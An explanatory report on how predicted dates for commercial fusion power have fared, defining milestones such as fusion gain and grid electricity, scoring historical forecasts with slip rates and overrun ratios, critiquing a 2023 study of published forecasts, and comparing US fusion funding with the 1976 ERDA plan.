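# Forecasting commercial fusion power and hypersonic passenger flight: how expert predictions of technology timelines have fared

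## What a technology date predicts and how it is scored

A technology forecast is a prediction of when a technical event will happen. Engineers make such forecasts to plan their work, companies make them to raise money, and most other people read them in newspapers as a round number of years. The records for fusion and very fast passenger flight are unusually long. Scientists have predicted dates for commercial fusion power since the 1950s, and aircraft makers and officials have predicted dates for very fast passenger flight since the 1960s. Nobody has yet sold electricity from a fusion plant. No hypersonic airliner exists, and Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to stay in service for long, sold a small fraction of the number its backers expected. Many of the predicted dates have now passed and can be checked, which is not yet true of most forecasts about newer technologies, including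 artificial intelligence.

Checking a predicted date takes more care than subtracting one year from another, mostly because people who name a year often don't say what is supposed to happen in it.

### Fusion and its milestones

Fusion, which powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Today's nuclear power stations use fission, which splits heavy nuclei. Most fusion projects plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a neutron. These products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the lost mass is released as energy, as Tammy Ma, who directs fusion technology work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

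Nuclei all carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot fuel. Magnetic machines aim for roughly 120 to 230 million degrees Celsius. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. The plasma must also be dense enough for frequent collisions, and it must hold its heat long enough for fusion to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it. The physicist John Lawson quantified these conditions in 1955. Half the density is enough if the plasma holds its heat for twice as long. Temperature can't substitute for either density or time, and Wurzel and Hsu (2025) advise readers to check the temperature behind any claimed record in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, a catalogue of what fusion experiments have achieved.

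The two main approaches to fusion use magnets and lasers. Magnetic machines hold a thin plasma in place with magnetic fields, usually inside a doughnut-shaped vessel called a tokamak. Laser machines crush a tiny capsule of fuel so hard and fast that it burns before it can fly apart. At the biggest of these, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, laser light heats a small metal can, which gives off X-rays that squeeze the capsule. John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who had the idea about sixty years ago, predicted that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the experiment that finally worked used two million joules.

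Physicists grade both laser and magnetic fusion by the fusion gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel to heat it. A Q of 1 is scientific breakeven. For lasers, the energy input is conventionally all the light delivered to the target, although in NIF's kind of target less than one per cent of that energy drives the fuel inward. NIF passed 1 on 5 December 2022, producing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of light, a Q of about 1.5. In April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a Q of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). No magnetic machine has reached a Q of 1. The best tokamak result is still 0.64, from the European machine JET in 1997. NIF was still the only machine above 1 as of August 2026, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written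 for Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The Massachusetts company expects its own tokamak, SPARC, to be next.

A fusion experiment can reach scientific breakeven and still fall far short of what a power station needs. AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* reported that NIF's lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity for each two-megajoule shot. The 2022 experiment therefore returned roughly one per cent of that energy, as heat rather than electricity. The laser also fired only about once a day at the time. Budil said at a press briefing covered by the American Physical Society (APS) that a commercial plant would need a few shots a minute.

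The arithmetic between Q and electricity is short, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, set it out. Let h be the fraction of the plant's own electricity use that arrives as heating, and e the fraction of the outgoing heat that the turbines turn back into electricity. For every unit of electricity that the plant feeds to itself, the amount left over for sale is

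e × h × (Q + 1) − 1

A steam turbine gives an e of about 0.4. Wurzel and Hsu put h at about 0.7 for magnetic machines and 0.1 for lasers. A magnetic plant at Q = 1 would therefore recover 0.56 units of electricity for each unit it used. To recover all the electricity it used, it would need a Q of about 2.6, and a laser plant would need 24. A plant with NIF's own laser, which turns less than one per cent of its electricity into light, would need about 365. At these minimums a plant would have no electricity left to sell. For practical power, Wurzel and Hsu think a magnetic plant needs a Q of around 20 and a laser plant around 100.

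The next milestone after scientific breakeven is the demonstration plant, the first fusion plant to put net electricity on a grid, whatever it costs. In the National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021), an expert committee set the minimum for such a plant at 50 megawatts for three hours. After that comes the commercial plant, which sells power at a price customers will pay without special support. The committee distinguished the two and wrote that a pilot plant, its name for the demonstration plant, does not have to prove the economics (National Academies). A three-hour run also leaves much of the engineering untested, including how the walls withstand months of neutron damage, whether damaged parts can be replaced by remote control, and whether the plant can breed its own tritium from lithium, which is necessary because nature supplies almost none.

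Companies divide this ladder differently. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Fifth step on the path to fusion energy* belongs to a series with six steps, in which the fourth is net energy from the plasma, the fifth is net electricity and the sixth is competitive electricity. Pacific Fusion's *Clarity and transparency on the path to fusion energy* has five milestones on top of a "foundation". The public therefore learns very little when a company announces its fourth milestone unless the company also says what that milestone is.

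### Mach numbers and the milestones of fast flight

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Sound travels at about 1,225 kilometres an hour at sea level and about 1,060 in the colder air at airliners' cruising altitude. Ordinary jets cruise at Mach 0.8 to 0.85. Flight above Mach 1 is supersonic, and by convention hypersonic flight starts at Mach 5, or about 5,300 kilometres an hour at that altitude. At that speed, London to New York would take a little over an hour, excluding climb and descent.

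Engineers set the start of hypersonic flight at about Mach 5 because heat begins to determine the whole design around that speed, although nothing changes abruptly there. Air that piles up against the nose of an aircraft reaches about 120 degrees Celsius at Mach 2 and about 1,000 at Mach 5.

A supersonic aircraft flies faster than the pressure waves it makes, so they pile up into shock waves that trail behind it in a cone. As the cone passes over people on the ground, they hear a sharp bang, often a double one, called a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, not only when it "breaks the sound barrier", so everyone under that part of the route hears it if the shock waves reach the ground. Governments have restricted supersonic airliners over land for that reason, which takes away many of the routes an airline would want to sell.

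High-speed passenger flight has its own series of milestones. The first is a prototype flight, and a forecaster should say whether that means the first take-off or the first flight at full speed. The second is certification, when a regulator accepts that the design meets the safety rules for carrying the public. The third is the first flight with paying passengers, and the fourth is a profitable fleet, with enough aircraft on enough routes for the business to continue without state support. An aircraft can reach one milestone and never reach the next. Concorde, for example, carried paying passengers from 1976, but its makers never recovered their development costs.

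Wurzel and Hsu ask what would count as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", named after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. They choose the point at which fusion energy equals the electricity drawn from the grid, rather than scientific breakeven. In 2022, NIF's fusion energy was roughly one per cent of the electricity it drew.

### What "twenty years" refers to

Two physicists who both say, in the same year, that fusion is 20 years away may still disagree by decades if one means a demonstration plant and the other means plants that utilities order because they are cheap.

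One plan can also yield several numbers. The National Academies committee concluded in 2021 that a US pilot plant should produce net electricity between 2035 and 2040. SciTechDaily's account of the same plan puts the first commercial plants in the 2040s and wider use around the middle of the century. A committee member asked how far off fusion was could have answered fifteen, twenty-five or thirty years, depending on which of these milestones they meant.

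Some forecasts disagree even after allowing for their different milestones. At the press conference on NIF's 2022 result, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Ignition accomplished NIF looks to the future*, several speakers described the US government's "bold decadal vision" of commercial fusion power within ten years. Budil, at the same event, expected that "a few decades of research" could put the country in a position to build a power plant. That is an earlier milestone than commercial power, yet Budil expected it to take longer. The gap may exist partly because Budil had laser fusion in mind while the government's vision covered every route, and surely also because a vision is a goal. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, uses "decadal timescale" in a still weaker sense, to mean that a credible path to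 pilot plants is in view, without promising that fusion will arrive in ten years.

Whether a forecast came true can depend on how a technical term is defined. A prediction of "ignition" at NIF by the end of 2021 would have been correct under one accepted definition, a burn that spreads through the fuel, because a shot achieved that in August 2021. It would have been wrong under the National Academies' definition, fusion energy greater than laser energy, which NIF did not meet until sixteen months after that shot, as Wurzel and Hsu explain.

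A predicted date can be scored only if it is attached to a milestone. If a forecaster said only "fusion", the charitable reading is the least demanding milestone an ordinary listener would have accepted, usually electricity on a grid.

### Where the dates come from

Who produced the date, and for what purpose, also matters. Individual scientists give dates in interviews, speeches and testimony. These dates tend to be round numbers for vaguely defined milestones, and the speaker loses little if they are wrong. Public programmes publish schedules with a year for each stage of design and construction. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has had several. A schedule is normally a conditional forecast because it assumes a budget. If the money doesn't arrive, the forecast hasn't been tested, and it would be unfair to count it as a plain miss, provided the forecaster stated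 the condition beforehand.

Companies set target dates, which are often specific. Helion Energy plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), and Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to have its first power plants feeding the grid in the early 2030s. These dates also help attract investors and customers. Other dates come from expert panels, such as the National Academies committee, and from Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Panels have more room than a lone speaker to give a range, define the event and list the assumptions.

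The dates from these four sources don't all mean the same thing. A panel's date may be the year by which it thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A company's target may be the year it would succeed if everything went right, and a manager who wants a team to hurry has reason to pick a date the team will probably miss. Missing such a target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than missing a best guess. But outsiders who plan around the date lose the same number of years either way, and the scores below measure that loss.

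### Slip rate and overrun ratio

When a forecaster gives a number of years remaining, add it to the year of the forecast and the result is the implied date. "Twenty years away" in 1980 implies 2000. If the same source gives a new figure later, the two implied dates show how far the milestone has moved. The slip rate is

s = (change in implied date) / (years elapsed)

When s = 0, the predicted date stays the same. When s = 1, it moves one year later for every year that passes, as in the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away. When s is negative, the predicted date moves earlier.

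An invented case shows how it works. In year 0 a laboratory says that its plant is 20 years away, so the implied date is year 20. In year 10 it says 15 years, so the implied date is now year 25. The date moved by 5 years while 10 went by, and s = 0.5. If that rate continues, the record runs like this:

| Year of forecast | Years said to remain | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 |
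| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 |

The plant opens in year 40, which is 30 years after the laboratory said it was 15 years away. As the middle column shows, each calendar year takes only 1 − s years off the predicted remaining time. If s stays constant below 1, a technology predicted to be R years away therefore arrives after R / (1 − s) years, or 15 / 0.5 = 30 in this case.

The rule is useful but sensitive to small errors in s when the slip rate is high. With R still at 15, an s of 0.8 gives 75 years and an s of 0.9 gives 150. The errors are seldom small, because people round their forecasts. If "20 years" meant anything from 17.5 to 22.5, and "15 years" a decade later meant anything from 12.5 to 17.5, the true slip rate over that decade could have been anywhere from 0 to 1. Over forty years, the same rounding would shift s by no more than about an eighth either way, so a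 long series of forecasts deserves much more trust than two made ten years apart. Nothing in physics or engineering keeps s constant, either. A project may slip for decades and then stop slipping once its hardest problems are solved.

A forecast can also appear to slip because the milestone has changed. For example, experts might all correctly expect a demonstration plant in year 20 and a commercial plant in year 30. If one says "fusion in 20 years" in year 0, meaning the demonstration plant, and another says the same in year 10, meaning the commercial plant, comparing the two quotations gives a slip rate of 1, although neither expected date has moved. It is hard to tell how much of fusion's reputation for delay comes from this, but a slip rate is suspect if it is computed from different speakers or from speakers who didn't define the event.

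A simpler score for finished projects is the overrun ratio, which is the time a project actually took divided by the time forecast for it. The invented laboratory forecast 20 years and took 40, a ratio of 2. If s is constant, every forecast in the series has the same ratio, 1 / (1 − s), so the forecast of 15 years in year 10 was also out by a factor of 2. The ratio makes long and short projects comparable but hides the size of the delay. A one-year job that takes three years has a ratio of 3 and is two years late, while a twenty-year programme that takes thirty has a ratio of only 1.5 but is ten years late.

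### Events that have not happened yet

A final overrun ratio can be calculated only once the technology arrives, which hasn't happened for commercial fusion or hypersonic airliners. For example, a 1980 forecast that a commercial fusion plant would open in 20 years would be 26 years late at the end of 2026, with an overrun ratio of 46 / 20, or 2.3. Both figures are lower bounds. If the plant opens in 2040, the final error will be 40 years and the ratio 3, and if no plant ever opens, there will be no final figure. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving them out would make forecasters look more accurate than they were by discarding the worst misses. Treating the error so far as final would also understate the error, though by less. The error should instead be recorded as "at least 26 years". A slip rate can be calculated before the technology arrives because it compares forecasts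 with one another.

This report does not score dates that are still in the future. As of December 2026, Helion's 2028 date is neither a hit nor a miss, however likely or unlikely it looks.

This produces a bias, because until an event happens, only forecasts that put it too early can be marked wrong. Someone who said in 1980 that commercial fusion would take 50 years gave a date of 2030 and isn't counted among the failures, and nobody can tell that a forecast was too late until a plant is running. Every date for commercial fusion that has passed so far was wrong, but this follows from the fact that no commercial plant exists. It would be just as true if the forecasts were scattered evenly around the right date.

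The share of all predicted dates that have passed without the technology arriving is better evidence of whether forecasters as a group are too early. The group may be sound if two in ten of its forecasters have missed. If nine in ten have, at least nine in ten were too early, and bad luck is a poor explanation, although forecasters who read the same papers and work on the same machines do not make independent forecasts. Distant dates matter as much as near ones for this count, but they are harder to find because news reports seldom feature predictions such as "not in my lifetime" in their headlines.

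## Dates that scientists have given for fusion power

Scientists were predicting dates for fusion power before any laboratory had come close to breakeven. Later writers usually quote only the year, so checking the original wording requires transcripts and press reports from the time. In several cases, that wording affects how accurate the prediction should be judged.

### Geneva and ZETA

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva in August 1955. He predicted in his opening address that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", and that this would solve the world's energy problem forever (IAEA, 2008). *The Atomic Future*, Time's report from the conference, turned his forecast into a more demanding one, "useful electric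 power" by 1975. Bhabha told the press that this was a conservative estimate. Scientific American reported the same twenty years that October.

Read literally, Bhabha's forecast was only moderately wrong. JET released up to two megawatts of controlled fusion power in 1991, 16 years after his deadline of 1975. But JET consumed far more energy than it released, and Bhabha was clearly talking about a usable source of power. If the milestone is electricity, the forecast will be at least 51 years late at the end of 2026, with an overrun ratio of at least 3.5.

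Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, was more cautious at the same conference. He called fusion a long-range project and expected uranium to remain the standard fuel for some time. In January 1958 he still thought a practical unit was "years and years" away, according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1958). His remarks have held up much better than Bhabha's, but they contain no year, so nobody can score them, few people quote them, and collections of dated forecasts leave them out.

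Later that month Britain's nuclear laboratory at Harwell showed journalists ZETA, a doughnut-shaped machine that heated deuterium to about five million degrees for a few thousandths of a second. According to Pease (2008), in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'*, most newspapers promised electricity from seawater in 20 years. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, said in Time's *Toward H-Power* that practical power would take at least ten years and might take 50, and that "Twenty plus is about the most reasonable guess". Most papers left out this range, which runs from 1968 to 2008 and has now passed entirely.

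The journalists also wanted to know whether ZETA's neutrons came from thermonuclear fusion, in which the whole gas is hot enough to react. A few fast particles striking slow ones also produce neutrons, but that process can never yield net power. The Harwell team left the question open in its prepared statements. Pressed for an answer, Cockcroft said he was 90 per cent certain that the fusion was thermonuclear. Alan Gibson, who worked on ZETA, told Pease that the reporters could not accept that the scientists didn't know. Later in 1958, Time reported, Harwell announced that the neutrons had come from fast particles striking slow ones.

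Summing up the second Geneva conference in September, Cockcroft agreed with Peter Thonemann, the leader of the ZETA team, that breakeven might well take ten years. It would then take at least another ten to find out whether an economic power station was practicable. His January estimate of "twenty plus" years had been for practical power itself, so a slip rate calculated from the number of years alone would miss the change of milestone.

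Thonemann's ten-year estimate implied breakeven in 1968. NIF reached it with lasers in 2022, 54 years later, and magnetic machines like the one Thonemann was running still haven't. The IAEA booklet credits the American physicist Edward Teller with a longer forecast, that people could exploit fusion before the end of the twentieth century.

Decades later, the trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that Bhabha was asked at the second conference how much longer fusion would take, and supposedly answered "Twenty minus two". The magazine gives no source. If the story is true, Bhabha's implied date had moved only from 1975 to 1976 in three years, and was still wrong by half a century.

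### Longer waits after 1958

Government scientists became warier of giving dates in the 1960s. Bishop, Dean and Post (2011), in *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research*, which the US Atomic Energy Commission sent to Congress in 1966, declined to predict when fusion would become a major power source, but had "virtually no doubt" that it would someday, once experiments had proved it feasible. By then researchers had abandoned the toroidal pinch, the approach behind ZETA, as hopelessly unstable, though it had once taken up a large part of the world's fusion effort.

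*Science News* reported on 17 February 1968 that David Rose, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years. Fusion might then need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. If development had started in 1973, fusion power would have arrived between 1993 and 2003. The magazine's heading was "Power within 30 years", although Rose's estimate extended to 35. Fifty years later, Temming reprinted the item in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* and reported that optimists now expected the first plants no sooner than 2040. That is at least 42 years after 1998, the middle of Rose's range, which gives a slip rate of at least 0.84 over the half century, though the two estimates come from different people.

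British ministers gave no date. David Price told Parliament in July 1970 about good results from the Soviet tokamak, then said it was hard to envisage a commercial reactor "within any meaningful time scale" (Hansard, 1970). The best-known dates of the 1970s came from a 1976 US government plan, which tied them to budgets.

Lord Marshall, a former chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, gave the House of Lords an unusually specific forecast in October 1985 (Hansard, 1985). If all went well, an extended JET might get more energy out of the plasma than went into it before the end of the 20th century. A new machine, perhaps running in the first decade of the 21st, might produce more fusion energy than the electricity it used. Net electricity would not come until "well into the next century", unless researchers skipped a step. Marshall expected fusion to meet all these technical goals but not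 to be economic.

Marshall was urging the Lords to be realistic, but his dates for the two steps that can be checked were still too early. No tokamak has achieved the first step, and no machine of any kind has achieved the second. The table shows the status of the scientists' dates at the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Implied date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | Usable fusion power | 1975 | At least 51 years late |
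| Cockcroft, January 1958 | Practical power | 1968 to 2008 | At least 18 years past the latest date |
| Thonemann, September 1958 | Breakeven | 1968 | 54 years late with lasers, at least 58 with magnets |
| Rose, 1968 | Power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | At least 23 years past the latest date |
| Marshall, 1985 | Q above 1 in a tokamak | By 2000 | At least 26 years late |
| Marshall, 1985 | Fusion energy above electricity used | 2001 to 2010 | At least 16 years past the latest date |
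| Marshall, 1985 | Net electricity | Well into the 21st century | Cannot yet be scored |

By the 2000s prominent scientists were predicting longer waits than Bhabha had. Chris Llewellyn-Smith, who chaired ITER's council, thought it would take considerably more than thirty years to deploy fusion on a large scale, according to Modern Power Systems. Michael Dittmar, a particle physicist, observed in *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) that even the most optimistic believers did not expect a first commercial prototype until after 2050. He believed that commercial fusion would never come, which is one of the few forecasts in this record that further delays cannot disprove.

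### Where the joke came from

Nobody has identified who first joked that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. The earliest printed example in Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* is from *Business Week* in 1990, where the physicist Robert Park attributed the line to "people" and added that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away. Popik traces the form to an older joke that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be.

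An earlier version of the joke appears in John Sheffield's record of a 1986 panel at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which includes the remark that commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away". The website Gizmodo looked for the joke's origin in its 2026 article *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* but did not find it. The article cites the same panel and one researcher's recollection of a fifty-year version from the 1960s, which is weaker evidence because it is a memory.

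The joke was therefore in print about thirty years after Bhabha's speech, when listeners could have checked the first forecasts. In the joke the wait for fusion stays the same, but in the early forecasts it grew. In 1955 Bhabha expected it to take 20 years, and in 1968 Rose expected 25 to 35. The physicist Peter Turchi has proposed a rule to fit this growth, in which the years remaining always equal the age of the research programme.

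### Forty-five texts from 1986 to 2022

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to test the joke that fusion is always years away by collecting published statements. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for terms like "fusion energy" combined with phrases like "years away", and followed references in the texts they found. They preferred journal articles but also accepted government reports, conference papers and opinion pieces. Screening titles, abstracts and full texts left 45 sources. They give the period covered as 1985 to 2022, although the oldest source is Sheffield's panel of 1986.

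The researchers recorded each source's forecast as a number of years, using the midpoint if it gave a range. They assigned each forecast to one of two milestones, a demonstration plant or the first commercial plant, and judged the milestone from context if the source didn't specify it. They then fitted a straight line and a curve to the forecasts for each milestone.

| Milestone | Fit | R-squared | p |
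|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration plant | Line falling 0.25 years per year | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| Demonstration plant | Curve peaking at 29.2 years in 2006 | 0.335 | 0.017 |
| Commercial plant | Line falling 0.43 years per year | 0.079 | 0.17 |
| Commercial plant | Curve peaking at 53.0 years in 2001 | 0.453 | 0.004 |

R-squared is the share of the variation that the fit accounts for. The p value is the chance of getting a fit at least this good from data with no real trend, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. The curves have p values below that threshold, but the straight lines do not, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation. In their discussion, Takeda and colleagues swap the two slopes in one sentence, then give them correctly in the next, as 2.5 years per decade for the demonstration plant and 4.3 for the commercial one.

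They conclude that the joke "is proven wrong, technically speaking", but the trend lines don't support so strong a claim. The predicted years remaining fall by 0.25 per calendar year for the demonstration plant and 0.43 for the commercial plant, so the predicted dates slip by 0.75 and 0.57 years per calendar year. These estimates are very uncertain. The published slopes and p values imply 95 per cent ranges for the slip rate of roughly 0.35 to 1.15 for the demonstration plant and −0.05 to 1.2 for the commercial plant. Both ranges include 1, the slip rate in the joke.

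The curves do suggest that expectations worsened until the early 2000s and then improved. Takeda and colleagues link the improvement to good results from JET and the Japanese tokamak JT-60 in the late 1990s, and later to NIF, ITER and private companies. They acknowledge that they can't tell from timing alone whether the companies caused the optimism or benefited from it. Takeda co-founded one such company, Kyoto Fusioneering.

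### Problems with the data

Oddly, the collection counts the joke that fusion is always decades away as a forecast. Eleven of the 26 entries for commercial fusion are versions of it, including one from a 2018 chapter that Takeda co-wrote. Another, counted as a forecast of 50 years, comes from a book whose stated purpose was to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues defend this by arguing that writers choose which number to repeat, so the number reflects their own expectations. They may be partly right, since the number in their sources was 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018. But a writer who repeats a joke about failed forecasts isn't necessarily making a forecast.

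The jokes do not cause the downward trend. Without them, the line fitted to the other 15 commercial entries falls somewhat more steeply, by about 0.6 years per year, with a p-value of about 0.23. Fifteen scattered numbers are too few to establish a trend, and including the jokes had made the sample look larger than it was.

Some other entries are misclassified. A 2005 article by Stephen Dean appears twice, once as 70 years and once as 50. An estimate that a burning plasma would come in 2035 at the earliest is listed as a forecast of a demonstration plant, although a burning plasma need not generate electricity. A report that most companies expected no grid power "until the 2030s at the earliest" is listed as a forecast of eight years, which treats a lower limit as a best guess.

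The trend in forecasts of a demonstration plant depends heavily on the only one made before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". Without it, the predicted wait in the remaining 22 forecasts falls by an average of 0.57 years per year (R-squared 0.26, p about 0.02), so the predicted date slips by 0.43 years per year. Writers since 2000 therefore seem to have shortened their expectations, and the joke that fusion is always decades away fits their forecasts less well than it fits the longer record. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not systematic, so different search terms or a few more old magazines could change the result again.

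The p values also assume that the entries are independent, and some may not be. The 2005 and 2012 editions of *Fusion: The Energy of the Universe*, by Garry McCracken and Peter Stott, both predict that a plant will put electricity into the grid "within 30 years". The implied date moved from 2035 to 2042, a slip rate of 1, quite possibly because nobody revised the sentence.

### Slip rates and a decade without slippage

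Takeda and colleagues summarise their findings in four numbers: fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 twenty years ago and 27.8 ten years ago, and is 17.8 years away now. Counting from publication in 2023 gives these implied dates:

| Year of expectation | Years away | Implied date | Slip rate over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 |
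| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | 0 |

In the first decade, the expected date slipped by almost two years for every year that passed. In the second it slipped by about one year per year, and in the third it did not move. Over the full thirty years the wait shrank by only 1.5 years, a slip rate of 0.95. A reader who hadn't seen the paper's conclusion might think these figures confirm the joke.

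The four numbers come from a fitted curve, not from averaging what scientists wrote at those times. They match the curve for the demonstration plant at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. Using those years would make each implied date a year earlier and leave the slip rates unchanged. The sources contain no forecast of a demonstration plant between 1989 and 2000, so the figure of 19.3 and the slip rate of 1.9 both depend heavily on that one remark from 1989. The curve is also a parabola, so it must fall as steeply as it rose. Extended in both directions, it puts fusion zero years away in about 1982 and again in about 2031.

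More data is available for the last decade. If a predicted date stays the same for ten years, the forecast may be sound, or it may be wrong and nobody has had reason to revise it yet. In 2023, most of the work that could delay a plant due in 2041, such as building it and testing its materials, still had to be done.

The forecasts also came from different people and projects. The 2012 entries come from the McCracken and Stott book and a European roadmap, while those for 2020 to 2022 come largely from American pilot-plant proposals, a British government project and private companies, all with earlier targets. The European programme's own forecasts moved later. Its 2012 roadmap aimed for fusion electricity by 2050, but according to a 2019 account of the roadmap, the demonstration plant would start operating in the 2050s. Takeda and colleagues entered the later forecast as 31 years, or 2050,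 the earliest year it allowed. Using the middle of the decade instead would give a slip rate of about 0.7. Some of the apparent stability therefore probably comes from adding newer, more ambitious projects to the sample while an older one continued to slip.

### What researchers have said since

A better test would be to ask the same group of fusion researchers, every few years, when they expect one defined event. Recent surveys have had other purposes. Fusion for Energy, which manages Europe's contribution to ITER, reported in its *Stakeholder Survey Analysis* (2025) that respondents wanted Europe to speed up its demonstration plant and avoid relying too heavily on ITER's timeline. *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (2026) surveyed people who work in fusion about their dealings with the public. It also cites an industry survey in which well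 over half of the responding companies expected fusion to reach the grid and become commercially viable within 15 years.

Individual answers have become more precise. A member of a House of Commons committee asked the physicist Nicholas Hawker, co-founder of the British company First Light Fusion, whether fusion was 20 years away. Hawker expected the physics to be proved in the 2020s, a pilot plant in the 2030s and cost-competitive power, on a small scale, in the 2040s. In May 2026 Carlos Romero-Talamás, who founded the fusion company Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that within ten years a machine would probably produce more energy than all its equipment consumed, with large-scale deployment to follow.

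Takeda told the same outlet about a poll of 4,000 members of the Japanese public. When asked when fusion would first generate electricity, 27 per cent chose "within 10 years", the most common answer. Takeda called this remarkable optimism and worried that society might expect fusion before industry was ready to build it.

Tammy Ma of Livermore told Gizmodo that fusion was worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five". Her remark was not a formal forecast, but ten to fifty years is also the range Cockcroft gave in 1958.

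## Public fusion programmes, their schedules and the funding argument

Unlike Bhabha and Cockcroft, government planners had to attach budgets to their dates. Their record can therefore help show, as the scientists' remarks can't, whether fusion is late because the forecasters were wrong or because nobody paid for what they proposed.

### The 1976 plan

Fusion researchers who argue about funding usually start from the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published in July 1976. The plan laid out five funding paths, called "Logics", towards a demonstration reactor that industry could readily scale up to commercial size.

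| Path | How the programme would run | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary steady level | Possibly never | No total given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth; new projects wait for money | About 2005 | 16.2 |
| Logic III | Aggressive; many problems tackled at once | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Logic IV | Accelerated; money a secondary limit | About 1993 | 14.8 |
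| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

The three middle paths had nearly the same total cost, although the slower ones would have required less money each year. Most of the money was for running the laboratories, and a slower programme would have run them for longer.

The phrase "fusion never" comes from Logic I, though the planners wrote only that at that pace a practical system "might never be built". The British physicist Steven Cowley told The New Yorker that actual spending had been close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there" (quoted on a blog by Steger, 2021).

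People who cite the plan today tend to leave out its second condition, that the pace would depend on physics and engineering results as well as funding. The planners worked out how different results would affect Logic III, their reference case. A 1979 review of the tokamak would decide the next step. If the results were as expected, the demonstration reactor would run in 1998. Better results would bring it forward to 1995 and poor ones would delay it to 2005, a ten-year range without any change of Logic.

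They also specified the intermediate machines. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in 1981, followed by an ignition or prototype machine in the mid-1980s and an experimental reactor making net electricity in the early 1990s. The United States built only TFTR.

### What the United States spent

*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a study for the Congressional Research Service, lists the money appropriated each year. Adjusted for inflation, the magnetic fusion budget peaked in fiscal year 1977, just after ERDA published its plan. In 1978 dollars, Logic III required $15.5 billion from 1978 to 1998, and Congress provided about $4.5 billion, or 29 per cent. The gap widened over time. In 1982 the programme received about $322 million against the $755 million in Logic III, and in 1998 about $99 million against $654 million.

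Early funding came much closer to what the slower Logic II required. In 1978 and 1979 Congress gave slightly more than Logic II called for, and over the seven years to 1984 it gave 87 per cent of the required total. By 1998 the cumulative figure had fallen to 41 per cent. The United States therefore stayed fairly close for several years to a path that was supposed to lead to a working reactor around 2005, before its funding fell well short.

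*Controlled Nuclear Fusion* (1978), an outside assessment by the National Research Council, was less definite about dates than ERDA. A small group of specialists wrote it for a wider study of energy. They thought it plausible that a prototype commercial reactor could succeed within 20 to 25 years, which implies 1998 to 2003, for $15 to 20 billion. They gave "no guarantee" and called their numbers highly speculative. They also drew on the government's cost estimates, so the assessment wasn't a fully independent check on ERDA's figures.

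Its members also worried that the early reactor designs looked too big and complicated to attract the electricity companies that were supposed to order them. One design for an 840-megawatt plant needed 1,500 megawatts to start up. Most of the group thought researchers could fix such faults, but a fully funded programme might still have ended in a demonstration plant that nobody wanted to copy.

### The 1980 Act

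The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which President Carter signed that October, set a national goal of operating a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". An engineering test machine was to run by 1990. The U.S. Congress defined the demonstration plant as a prototype that need not compete on price. In Congress's view, progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and speeding it up would require increasing funding by 25 per cent in each of fiscal years 1982 and 1983 and doubling it within seven years, not counting inflation.

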